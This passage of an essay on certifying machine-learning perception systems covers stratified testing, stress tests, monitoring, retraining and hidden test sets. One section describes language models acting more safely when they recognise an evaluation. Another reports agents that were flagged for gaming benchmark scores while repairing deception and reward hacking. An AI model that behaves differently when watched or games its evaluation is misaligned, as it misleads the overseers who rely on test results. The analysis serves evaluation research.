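The weighted estimate is accurate only if the weights are. If banked aircraft made up 10% of encounters instead of 0.6%, as they might near an airfield used for aerobatics, the same detector would miss 2.8% of aircraft overall. A larger test would not correct this error, because the error comes from the proportions used to combine the two strata, even when the miss rate in each is measured accurately.

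Without weights, the certifier can still set a limit on the miss rate in each stratum. If the miss rate is below 1% in every stratum, it is below 1% overall for any mixture of them. With 20 strata, this takes 20 × 299 = 5,980 images with no misses. The certifier does not need the Bonferroni correction here, because the detector has to pass every stratum. A detector with a miss rate of 1% or more in any stratum has at most a 5% chance of passing that stratum, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

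Good detectors have the opposite problem, since they get 20 chances to fail. If a detector's true miss rate is 0.1% in every stratum, a tenth of the allowed rate, it has only about a one in 400 chance of finding the aircraft in all 5,980 images. Larger samples that allow a few misses would solve this, but the certifier would need many more images of rare conditions.

Weighting whole strata also doesn't help if the testers picked only the hardest images within each one, because the certifier would then overestimate the miss rate for ordinary banked aircraft. A case that an expert invents to break the detector, such as a banked aircraft half hidden by cloud at dusk, has no known probability, so it belongs in a separate pass-or-fail test that doesn't count toward the estimate. Failures there could still be a reason to refuse a certificate.

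Willers and colleagues argue that people define strata by conditions such as weather and bank angle, but a network responds to patterns of pixels. The inputs that are rare and difficult for the network may therefore not match any condition a person would list. The MLEAP project found no method that could automatically determine whether a data set is complete. Stratifying gives good estimates for the conditions that somebody thought of and recorded, but it can't show that the list is complete.

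### Equal scores, different models

Two detectors can score the same on a test set and behave very differently once deployed. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The procedure returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily.

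The team, most of whom worked at Google, trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from patients' records. They varied only choices that did not affect the test score, such as the random seed, which determines the random steps in training. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to check behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. In all four areas, they found models with equivalent test scores that performed differently on the stress tests.

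Underspecification is a different fault from training data that favours the wrong features. D'Amour and colleagues cite an example of the latter, a skin cancer model that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have used information that was not in the picture, so a model needed the ink to get the best possible score. Training again with another seed would probably produce the same fault. In an underspecified case, a model without the fault could score just as well, but the developer could not identify it from the score.

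The sky-dependent detector described earlier could arise this way. If nearly all the training and test images showed aircraft against the sky, one version might recognise the shape of an aircraft and another might recognise any dark patch surrounded by blue, and both would do well on the test. Keeping the test set secret or adding more images of the same kind would not help.

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that could distinguish the two versions. First, the certifier can compare scores between slices, if the set includes some aircraft against fields. Second, the certifier can test on data that differs from the training data in a known way, such as images from another camera. Third, the certifier can change one thing in an image, for example by placing the same aircraft against sky and then against fields, and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't.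 The certifier can run the third kind without knowing how common each background is.

This is another reason for a certificate to cover one fixed model and not the training procedure that produced it. If a company loses the certified parameters and retrains on the same data with a new seed, the new detector may match the old one's test score but have a weakness the old one lacked. Developers can check for such differences before certification by training several versions with different seeds and running the same stress tests on each. If the results vary widely, the training data does not determine how the model should behave in those conditions.

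### Changes after the certificate

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the period when the test team collected the images. Willers and colleagues note that new vehicles that look different will come onto the roads during a product's life. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer that must then detect people in winter clothes.

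Some changes affect only how common each condition is. In the example with strata, the overall miss rate rose from 2.05% to 2.8% when the share of banked aircraft rose to 10%, although the detector stayed the same. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), such changes tend to do harm because training usually lowers the overall error rate by accepting worse performance on rare cases, so errors increase if those cases become common. This often happens when a hospital with different patients adopts a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital.

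A certifier can handle this kind of change by updating the weights, as long as somebody keeps counting how often each condition occurs in service. A new type of aircraft is harder to handle because no stratum contains it, and the old test results are little evidence of how the model will perform on it. The National Academies conclude that safety-critical systems in open environments need a permanent process for detecting new things, collecting data on them and retraining. But a certificate covers a fixed model, which this process will soon replace, and each retrained model needs a new test.

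### When a language model recognises the test

Language models raise another problem, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model may detect signs that a prompt comes from a test, such as an artificial scenario or an unusually tidy question, and respond differently than it would in ordinary use. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example if the model learned in training to answer exam-like questions especially carefully.

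If a model behaves more safely when it recognises a test, the measured rate of unsafe answers can be far lower than the rate in use. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to 1% of the prompts it takes to be real and to none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the test prompts, the certifier will measure a rate of 0.1%. If it never mistakes a real prompt for a test, the rate in use will be 1%, ten times as high.

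Keeping the prompts secret does not prevent this, because the model responds to their style and does not need to have seen them before. Adding more prompts in the same style would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure. Prompts sampled from records of real use would be harder to recognise, though users' privacy may limit what a certifier can collect. Staged tests of an aircraft detector can mislead in a similar way. If the test team always films hired aircraft flying steady turns at the same distance, the detector may do better on those flights than on real traffic.

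### Stress tests and formal proofs

Stress tests take little time compared with billions of hours of flying, and they are the most direct way to find the differences that D'Amour and colleagues describe. They can show that a detector has a weakness but not how often that weakness will matter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) regard stress testing of software mainly as a debugging aid. An engineer who loads a bridge beyond its normal limit can conclude that it will hold a lighter load, but software may fail on an ordinary combination of inputs after handling an extreme one.

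For image detectors, some conditions, such as distance and fog thickness, behave more like a load. A detector that finds an aircraft at 1,500 metres will usually find it at 500. But this has to be tested, and many conditions, such as the background, have no natural scale from easy to hard.

Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a model is correct for every input in some range. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, applied it to a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. They trained a second network, called a decoder, to draw the camera image for any given distance and angle of the car. They divided the possible distances and angles into 400 cells. For each cell, they used a program to try to prove that the estimate would be within 0.25 metres of the truth for every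 image the decoder could draw. If the program found a larger error, it returned the distance and angle at which the error occurred, which can help a developer decide what new data to collect.

Each proof covers infinitely many images, which no test set can do, but only images that the decoder can generate, and a real road may look different. The experiment used simulated images of 16 × 16 pixels, while a two-megapixel camera image has almost 8,000 times as many. The National Academies report that current methods do not scale to large networks, and that nobody knows how to formally define a statement such as "there is a car in this image". At present, proofs can support narrow claims about an aircraft detector, such as that it tolerates very small changes to an image, but not the claim that it will find aircraft.

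### Monitoring and staged deployment

A runtime monitor checks a model while it is in use and triggers a safe response, such as warning the pilot, when it detects a likely error. Many monitors flag inputs that differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues think a monitor should be judged by how many wrong predictions it catches rather than how well it detects unusual inputs, because some unusual inputs are harmless and some familiar ones still cause errors.

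By that standard, a monitor needs a large test set too. Suppose a detector misses 2% of aircraft and the developer claims that the monitor flags at least 99% of those misses. Confirming this with 95% confidence requires 299 misses, all of them flagged. Collecting that many misses takes about 15,000 images of aircraft. A monitor for new kinds of object is even harder to test, because testers can only use objects they already know about. The National Academies note that nobody can check before deployment whether these represent the new objects that will appear later.

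With staged deployment, a regulator lets a few aircraft use the detector under restrictions and relaxes the restrictions as experience accumulates. These aircraft fly in real conditions, so the sampling problem is smaller, at least for the places where they fly. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini described accepting a less strict requirement early in a system's life as one honest response to the limits of testing. The regulator would then have to decide openly how much risk is acceptable, rather than overstate the evidence.

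Evidence from flights accumulates slowly. If 100 aircraft each fly 1,000 hours in a year without a failure, their record shows a failure rate below about 3 per 100,000 hours. At the same usage, a fleet of 10,000 would show a rate below about 3 per 10 million hours after a year without failures, and would need about 300 such years to show a rate below one per billion. Changing the model would also weaken the earlier evidence, because the change may introduce a new fault. Failures are also hard to count, because a detector does not record the aircraft it misses. The operator would need to find them using radar or the position reports that other aircraft broadcast.

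A company can also point to its record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no prior opinion should give it a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding again. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8%. They find that combining this record with a flawless test justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong.

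### Why certifiers still want a held-back test

A certifier can accept all of these arguments and still insist on a held-back test, because the supplements depend on one. If a developer retrains on the stress tests, they become validation data and the certifier needs new ones. A monitor needs to be checked on errors not used to tune it, and a decoder on real images not used to train it. Before the first stage of deployment, the regulator needs some evidence that the detector is safe enough to fly.

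The National Academies' report supports this position. It says that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards and that developers should verify performance in every scenario instead of relying on an average. But it also says that verification has to rely on testing because formal methods are so limited, and that a separate team should collect the test data.

A modest test is also very good at rejecting bad detectors. A detector that misses 5% of banked aircraft has less than a one in a million chance of passing a test that requires it to find all 299. A certifier still has just as strong a case for refusing a detector that fails, because the reliability engineers' calculations limit only what can be concluded from a pass.

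## Does retraining repair the class of failure or only the cases found?

When a certifier rejects a detector, the developer usually retrains it on images like the ones it failed on. Developers expect the repair to extend to similar images that nobody has collected yet, but AMLAS warns that it may cover only the failures they have seen. Each round of retraining makes the detector safer in flight if the repair extends to those uncollected images, but otherwise much of the effort goes into raising a validation score.

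Hawkins and colleagues give two reasons why a model may fail on new data. The development data may lack some feature of the operational domain, or small changes to an image may cause the model to make errors. Collecting images of steeply banked aircraft adds a missing feature to the data, but it may do little for a detector that finds a banked aircraft in one frame and loses it when the aircraft moves by a few pixels.

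### A test that separates the two views

A random split of the new images cannot show whether retraining repaired the class of failure or only the cases found. Suppose the developer hires one light aircraft to bank at 45 to 60 degrees over one airfield, retrains on most of the images and tests on the rest. A good score could mean that the detector has learned to find banked aircraft in general, or only this one. To tell the difference, the developer has to keep whole groups out of retraining, such as aircraft types, airfields or ranges of bank angle, and measure four things.

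| Test images | Example | What a good result would show |
|---|---|---|
| The same objects in the repaired condition | The hired aircraft banking at 50 degrees on another day | The detector learned more than the individual images |
| Held-out objects or places in the repaired condition | Another type banking at 50 degrees over another airfield | The repair covers the class |
| Neighbouring conditions | Banks of 30 or 75 degrees | The repair extends beyond the range of the new data |
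| Everything else | Level aircraft | Retraining did no damage |

The first two rows give a simple measure of how far a repair extends:

transfer = (fall in error on held-out objects) / (fall in error on the objects used for retraining).

A value near 1 means the developer has repaired the class, and a value near 0 means the repair covers only the objects in the new data. The developer also needs a comparison model, retrained on the same number of new images chosen without regard to the failure. In the HUDD experiments, most of the improvement came from adding new images of any kind.

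### Familiar objects in strange poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, carried out much of this test on computer-generated images. They bought 3D models of 30 objects, each from a different ImageNet class, such as school bus or fire engine, and rendered them against a plain grey background. Google's Inception-v3 classifier correctly named 83% of the renders in ordinary views, compared with 77% of real ImageNet photographs, so these renders were no harder for it than photographs.

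The team then rotated and moved each object at random and rendered three million images of it. The classifier's median accuracy across objects was 3.09%, with a range from 0.3% for the jeep to 50% for the umbrella. Typically, a rotation of 8 to 10 degrees or a shift of 2 pixels could make a correct answer wrong. Most of the failing poses also caused errors in other models, including 75.5% of those tried on YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs.

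These figures describe performance if every pose were equally common, so they are not failure rates for real traffic, where buses are rarely upside down. But such poses do occur after accidents, and the team found real photographs of objects at odd angles that the classifier also got wrong.

Alcorn and colleagues tried to repair AlexNet by adding 1,300 misclassified renders of each of 30 objects, 39,000 in all, to the ImageNet training images and training the network on the combined set. They then tested it on a million random poses of each object and on seven new objects from the same classes.

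| Objects | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 used for retraining | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Seven held out | 99.81% | 89.2% |

The error fell by 93 percentage points on the retraining objects and by 10.6 on the held-out ones, so about 11% of the improvement transferred. The network had learned those particular objects but little about their classes. It had done more than memorise images, because it worked on hundreds of thousands of new poses of each object it had trained on. Similarly, an aircraft detector could find the hired aircraft at any bank angle and still miss other types.

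Even the 11% may overstate the improvement. Every added image had a grey background, unlike the ImageNet photographs, so the network could have used the background to narrow its answer to 30 classes. Guessing at random among those would be right 3.3% of the time. The retrained network also still misclassified a third of the held-out images with high confidence, compared with almost half before.

The retrained network scored 56.5% on ordinary photographs, the same accuracy that Recht and colleagues measured for AlexNet on the original ImageNet test images, so the repair seems to have done little harm elsewhere.

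In this experiment, retraining was unlikely to help with new objects. The added images showed only one school bus, so the network could fit them without learning what school buses have in common. Alcorn and colleagues suspect that many more objects would have helped, but they could not test this because no large public collection of 3D models was good enough.

### Newer models and unusual poses

At least one later model handles rotated objects better. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed people and models 147 rendered images of 51 objects, some upright and some rotated. Each image came with two names to choose from, so guessing would score 50%. People with unlimited time correctly named 98.9% of the rotated objects, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%. The best of five vision-only networks scored 70.1%,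 although it made no mistakes on upright objects. The GPT-4 and Claude models in the test also did much worse on rotated objects.

The test was harder for networks than for people because another network, EfficientNet, had already misclassified about half the rotated images. On the other half, the best vision network scored 82%. Ollikka and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that EfficientNet fails on 14.5% of random rotations. Alcorn and colleagues found a much higher failure rate, 97%, for Inception-v3, but they also varied the object's distance and position.

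All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores do not describe 2026 systems. Gemini's result shows that a model can nearly match people on this task, but it is not evidence that targeted retraining works, because the team tested Gemini through its public interface and could not examine its training data.

*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) finds that data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing images, is not an easy fix for these failures. Collecting real images would take an enormous effort at the scale of the best networks of the time, one of which was trained on 300 million images. The task is easier for a developer who only needs to cover aircraft and has a renderer that can produce any bank angle, but that developer still needs 3D models of many aircraft types.

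### A-Eye: driving by what the network sees

Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022), in *A-Eye*, tested whether a network improves on dangerous scenes after training on similar ones. Their network labels every pixel of a street image as road, vehicle, pedestrian or one of 13 other classes. They connected it to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where two people shared control of one car. One drove while seeing only the network's labels. The other saw the normal picture and took over when the first driver was about to cause an accident. The system then saved the previous three seconds as a corner case.

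The team stopped training a network early so that they could find failures quickly. In drives with this network, the second driver had to intervene every 3.34 km on average. The team chose 50 corner cases involving pedestrians from these drives and used the resulting 1,500 frames to replace 1,500 of the 5,100 ordinary training frames.

The new frames contained many more pedestrians than the old ones, which could improve the network even if the danger of the scenes made no difference. The team therefore made a third training set with about as many pedestrian pixels but no corner cases. They fully trained a network on each set and tested all three on 21 new corner cases and 21 ordinary scenes. The scores are intersection over union, calculated from pixels instead of boxes and averaged over five experiments.

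| Training data | Pedestrians, corner cases | Pedestrians, ordinary scenes | All classes, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.0% | 49.4% | 76.1% |
| More pedestrians | 54.0% | 55.9% | 75.5% |
| Corner cases | 56.8% | 53.8% | 75.2% |

Training on corner cases raised the pedestrian score on new corner cases by 10.8 points. Extra pedestrians alone raised it by 8.0, so choosing dangerous scenes added 2.8 points. According to the paper's text, however, extra pedestrians did not help and corner cases added 2.19%. Those statements match the corner-case scores for all classes together, which were 69.5% before the additions, 69.1% with extra pedestrians and 71.7% with corner cases.

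Pedestrian detection also improved in ordinary scenes, though less than with the extra pedestrians alone. The average over all 16 classes dropped by 0.9 points. Because pedestrians gained 4.5 points, the other 15 classes must have lost about 1.3 points each on average. Part of this loss may come from the ordinary frames that the team removed, in which case a developer could avoid that part by keeping them.

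### What 21 test scenes can show

The 21 corner cases contain 630 frames, but each case is a single three-second scene, so the frames count as little more than 21 independent observations. If a network had handled all 21 scenes perfectly, a certifier could conclude with 95% confidence only that the network fails on fewer than about 13% of such scenes.

A comparison between two networks can be more precise, because both are tested on the same scenes. If they were equally good, each would do better on about half of the 21. One would have to do better on at least 16 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Kowol and colleagues report averages, not how many scenes each network did better on, so the 2.8 points could reflect a few scenes. Repeating the training five times reduces the effect of chance in training, but not in which scenes the test contains.

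The team also drove with the three fully trained networks, without telling the drivers which was which.

| Training data | Distance driven | Corner cases | Distance per corner case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 121 km | 13 | 9.3 km |
| More pedestrians | 163 km | 21 | 7.8 km |
| Corner cases | 153 km | 11 | 13.9 km |

The last network went furthest between corner cases, which is consistent with the repair working. But if the ordinary and corner-case networks were equally safe and failures came at random, the corner-case network would still show an advantage at least this large about one time in five. The drives also used the same maps, weather and drivers as before, so they test whether the repair extends to new encounters in familiar towns, but not whether it would extend to a new town.

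### How a repair can move the failure

Retraining a model for one condition can make it worse in another. In *survAIval*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2023) started with a network trained in clear daytime weather and retrained one copy each for rain, fog and night, using 2,100 images of each condition. They trained another copy on all three conditions. The table gives the pedestrian scores, again as intersection over union.

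| Network | In the condition it was retrained for | In clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Not retrained | 48.7% |
| Rain | 48.5%, up from 36.8% | 37.9% |
| Fog | 30.1%, up from 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Night | 40.2%, up from 6.3% | 29.2% |
| All three | 47.1% in rain, 32.6% in fog, 36.9% at night | 45.1% |

The network retrained on fog alone gained 28 points in fog but lost 41 in clear weather, so it would be far more dangerous than the original for most drivers. The network retrained on all three conditions lost less than 4 points in clear weather and did about as well in each condition as the network retrained on that condition alone.

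The test drives could not reveal the damage because the team drove each specialist only in its own condition. The specialists had one corner case in six hours of driving, compared with seven for the combined network in the same conditions. Kowol and colleagues suggest that cars could switch between specialists, but they urge caution because the observations are so few. A car using the fog network would need a reliable way to detect that the fog had lifted.

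Retraining on failures can also make a model worse when the labels are wrong. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images and trains on its own apparent failures. In an audit of 100 such failures, 37 had wrong labels, so the model may have been right in many of those cases. On a carefully labelled test, the original model scored 87.4%, while a version retrained without checking the labels scored 80.8%. A version trained only on failures that had passed a check scored 11.6 points higher than the unchecked one.

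Most of the loss came from negated questions, such as whether a picture contains no dog. The unchecked model scored 6 points lower on these questions, on average, with the image than without it. It had apparently learned to answer from the wording. The developers' usual benchmarks did not reveal the problem, because the two retrained versions scored within 0.7 points of each other on every one. Retraining on the misplaced aircraft labels described earlier could do the same kind of damage.

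### Ten repairs to language models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner used several kinds of held-out test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. They built AI agents that propose and run training methods to correct another language model's behaviour. The study covered ten failures, including deception, revealing private information and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and, in the main experiments, repaired small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

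The measures played different roles, and the same measure could change roles between experiments.

| Measure | How the study used it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks per failure | Agents saw their scores after each attempt | Validation |
| One held-out benchmark per failure | Agents never saw it, but the researchers used it to choose one of the leading methods for further tests | A test of the top-ranked method, validation for the chosen one |
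| Petri, in the main experiments | The researchers ran it on the chosen method | Test |
| Petri, in later experiments on larger models | Agents tried to improve its score | Validation |
| Benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions | Each method had to pass | Validation |

Petri is an open-source tool in which one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge model grades the behaviour. It shares no scenarios or format with the benchmarks, so it tests whether the improvement extends to very different cases. Some held-out benchmarks were much closer to the ones that guided the work. The held-out set for power seeking, for example, consisted of other games from the same collection.

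For all ten failures, the model repaired with the top-ranked method did better than the unrepaired model on the held-out benchmark. It also did better under Petri for almost every failure and conversation length. This is good evidence that repairs can extend beyond the cases that guided them. However, a repaired model can do better than the unrepaired one and still have the failure.

The scores on the guiding benchmarks are less reliable. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score on deception and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues warn that their best scores are biased upwards, because each is the highest of roughly 150. They also flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those, the agent reran the same method to try for a better score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

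When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The full set of benchmarks for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into answering harmful requests, contained harmful requests disguised in three ways. A method had to work against all three to score well, so learning to spot one disguise was not enough.

In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri scores to guide the training. The trained model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Petri scores were used during training, the 65% is a validation score and needs confirmation from a different test.

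### What the capability check missed

The study's appendix shows that scores for following instructions fell after all ten repairs, and by 9.5 to 12 points after five of them. The repair for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. These results support a weaker claim than Anthropic's summary, which says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

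The repairs still passed because the check rejected a method only if its confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 instruction-following prompts, the check could detect only drops of at least roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but cannot certify that capability is unchanged.

If the repairs had no effect and the comparisons were independent, ten falls out of ten would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The comparisons were not independent, because several repairs started from the same model and all used the same prompts. Still, the consistent direction suggests that the repairs did some real harm. The researchers could have measured this harm better by comparing the two versions prompt by prompt, since both answered the same 200 prompts.

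Repairing one safety failure can also worsen another. Chen and colleagues note that training a model to behave consistently can reinforce bad tendencies it already has. In the experiment on Claude Opus 4.8, they therefore rejected any method that significantly worsened any of the ten failures or made the model refuse more harmless requests.

### When repair extends, and how to settle the open cases

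In these experiments, repairs tended to generalise along the dimensions in which the new training data varied. Alcorn and colleagues varied the pose but used one object per class, and their network learned to handle new poses but not new objects. Repairs to language models generalised when guided by several benchmarks but not when guided by only one. Retraining did the most damage when the new data was narrow, as with fog, or wrong, as with the unchecked labels. None of these experiments varied the diversity of a detector's training data while holding everything else fixed, so the pattern is plausible but not established.

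An experiment on aircraft taxiing also suggests that broad data can matter more than data targeted at known failures. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that training on a new, general set of simulated images removed failures caused by time of day and clouds, though other failures remained. Adding the failures found in testing to the existing data did no better than generating a larger training set from scratch. Developers also have little guidance on repairs that change the model instead of its data. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a survey, described finding a general method for using test results to improve a model as an open challenge.

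To test the hypothesis directly, an aircraft developer could retrain four copies of the detector that misses 30% of steeply banked aircraft, each on the original data plus 600 new images. For three copies, the new images would show steeply banked aircraft of one, five and twenty types respectively. The fourth copy would get ordinary images as a comparison. Repeating each training run with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

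The test should use many aircraft types that are absent from the training data. Suppose the developer can collect 600 test images of banked aircraft, the true miss rate after repair is 10%, and the correlation between errors on the same type is 0.2. Sixty images of each of 10 types would give as much information as about 47 independent images, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Twenty images of each of 30 types would give as much as 125, with a margin of about 5 points. The developer would also test shallower and steeper banks, and compare the old and new detectors image by image on level aircraft.

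If the miss rate on unfamiliar types stays near 30% with one training type but falls towards 10% with twenty, the developers' expectation holds as long as they collect varied data. If it stays near 30% even with twenty, the warning in AMLAS applies to this detector, and the developers should assume that it still misses steeply banked aircraft of any type absent from its training data. If the miss rate also falls in the comparison copy, ordinary new images were enough without the special flights.

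## Can an outside party keep a test set secret, representative and correct?

A test on unfamiliar aircraft types works only if the developer does not know which types the certifier will use. An outside laboratory can keep the list secret, so the developer's engineers cannot tune the detector to it, even by accident. Critics object that the developer then cannot check the test. Nobody outside the laboratory would notice a misplaced label, and a hidden set can leak, become outdated or include conditions that the developer never claimed to handle. Several organisations have held hidden test data for years, and their record shows how serious these problems are in practice.

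### How four organisations hold hidden data

NIST has the longest record as an outside tester. In its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, companies submit compiled software, and NIST runs it on its own computers against photographs it does not release. To catch faulty installations before the test, each company first runs its software on a small set of public images, and NIST checks that its installed copy produces the same output.

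Most of the photographs come from visa applications, arrests and border crossings, so no developer influenced which ones were included. The collection is also larger than most companies could assemble. For a 2019 report on demographic differences, NIST ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common in some groups than in others. The photographs are less useful to a company whose software monitors shop entrances, where people do not pose and the light may be poor.

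The people in these photographs did not volunteer for a software test, and some critics object to any use of the photographs. Keeping them at NIST at least avoids sending them to dozens of companies. Hospitals have the same reason to prefer that one central organization hold their patients' images. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US repository that began with images of COVID-19 patients, removes information that identifies patients, publishes about 80% of its images and withholds the other 20% for independent tests.

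A purely random split could leave too few patients from some groups in the smaller part. MIDRC therefore groups patients by race, age, sex, ethnicity, COVID-19 status and type of scan, then splits each group separately. In trials on 5,000 patients, this balanced the two parts better than random splitting did, except for very rare groups, because a group of three patients, for example, cannot be divided 80 to 20.

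The method makes the hidden part resemble the published part, but both may differ from the patients the device will be used on. If few rural hospitals contribute images, both parts will have too few rural patients. Patients from one hospital can also end up in both parts, so a model that has learned the quirks of that hospital's scanners keeps that advantage on the hidden part.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, built AILuminate to measure how often language models give harmful answers. Several language models together judge the answers, and MLCommons reports an overall grade and a grade for each of 12 kinds of hazard. It keeps 12,000 prompts hidden and has another 12,000 of the same kind for practice, which show developers what the test looks like without revealing the hidden prompts. If a model does much better on the practice prompts than on the hidden ones, its developer has probably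 tuned it to the practice prompts.

ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation, tests models on puzzles in which they have to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. Companies offer their largest models only over the internet, so a tester has to send the puzzles to the developer's computers, a problem that NIST avoids. ARC Prize therefore keeps two hidden sets. It uses the "semi-private" set for these models and accepts some risk of a leak. It reserves the private set for a Kaggle contest, where entrants hand over their programs and Kaggle runs them without an internet connection.

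The first private set had 100 puzzles and was used in four contests between 2020 and 2024. ARC Prize estimates that entrants received about 10,000 scores from it. With 100 puzzles, even the score of a single program fixed in advance has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. For the second version of the benchmark, released in 2025, ARC Prize wrote new puzzles and tested them on people to make the sets equally hard.

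| Holder | Who collects | Who labels | Who runs the model | What the developer learns | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, face recognition | Government agencies, in their ordinary work | The same agencies, through their identity records | NIST | Published error rates for each kind of photograph | About once every four months |
| MIDRC, sequestered part | Hospitals | Hospitals and radiologists | MIDRC or a contest's organisers | Performance scores | Set for each evaluation |
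| AILuminate | Suppliers hired by MLCommons | Language models that judge each answer | MLCommons | Grades, overall and by hazard | By arrangement |
| ARC Prize, semi-private set | ARC Prize | The puzzles' designers | ARC Prize, through the developer's servers | A score | ARC Prize decides |
| ARC Prize, private set | ARC Prize | The puzzles' designers | Kaggle, offline | A score | Daily limit during a contest |

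An aircraft detector has to run on a computer in the aircraft, so its developer can give it to the certifier to test, as face recognition companies do with their software. The certifier then never has to send test images outside its building.

### How a team evaded ImageNet's submission limit

The organisers of the ImageNet contest published their test images but kept the labels, and a server scored each team's answers. Each team could submit at most twice a week. In June 2015 the organisers announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months. They barred the team for a year, and Baidu dismissed the team's leader.

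The team had claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.82% for Google. An answer counted as correct if the right class was among the model's five best guesses. If 200 equally good models made unrelated errors, the luckiest one's error rate on the 100,000 test images would be about 0.18 percentage points below its true rate. With the roughly 48 submissions that the rules allowed in the same period, the difference would be about 0.15 points. The extra submissions therefore gained the team very little if it only picked its best score. It could have gained more by using the scores to guide its next models.

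The organisers kept the labels secret but did not know at first that 30 accounts belonged to one team. A certifier has an easier task, because it deals with companies under contract and can make them declare their subsidiaries and earlier attempts. It still needs a log of every run, or it may never notice that a company has exceeded the limit.

### FrontierMath and the sponsor's access

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI uses it to test language models and has made only twelve of the problems public. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI, whose models it would be testing, had paid for the benchmark.

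Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and had access to them and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with them.

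OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally, Epoch said in the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. OpenAI staff have denied using the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3, the company's leading models at the time.

The published scores do not show whether OpenAI misused its access. In December 2024 OpenAI claimed that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, while Epoch measured about 10% the following April. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version and that the set of problems had changed in between, so the gap is not evidence of misuse.

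Withholding some problems from OpenAI allowed a better check for misuse. In Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 non-public problems and Epoch withheld the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once in two runs: five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of OpenAI's 28 (11%). Misuse would have produced a higher rate on the problems OpenAI had.

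With so few solved problems, though, only a very large advantage could have been detected. If access made no difference and both groups were equally hard, at least seven of the eight solved problems would fall among OpenAI's 28 about 7% of the time. The result would have been significant at the 5% level only if all eight were among the 28.

Epoch controlled the tests but did not own the problems. A certifier in that position could run an honest test and still be unable to show the problems to an independent expert. The certifier of an aircraft detector should therefore own the test images. A developer may help pay for them, but the contract should give it no right to see them or to decide who else can see them.

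### Errors that outsiders could not see

Expert mathematicians reviewed each FrontierMath problem for correctness. From second reviews of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about one problem in 20 needed correction. But in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June that changed 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Those 147 problems are 42% of the original 350.

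If the earlier sample was typical, the second reviewers noticed only about one faulty problem in eight. This comparison is rough, because the two reviews may have covered different problems and counted errors differently. But it suggests a certifier can't assume that a second expert review will find most of the errors in a test set.

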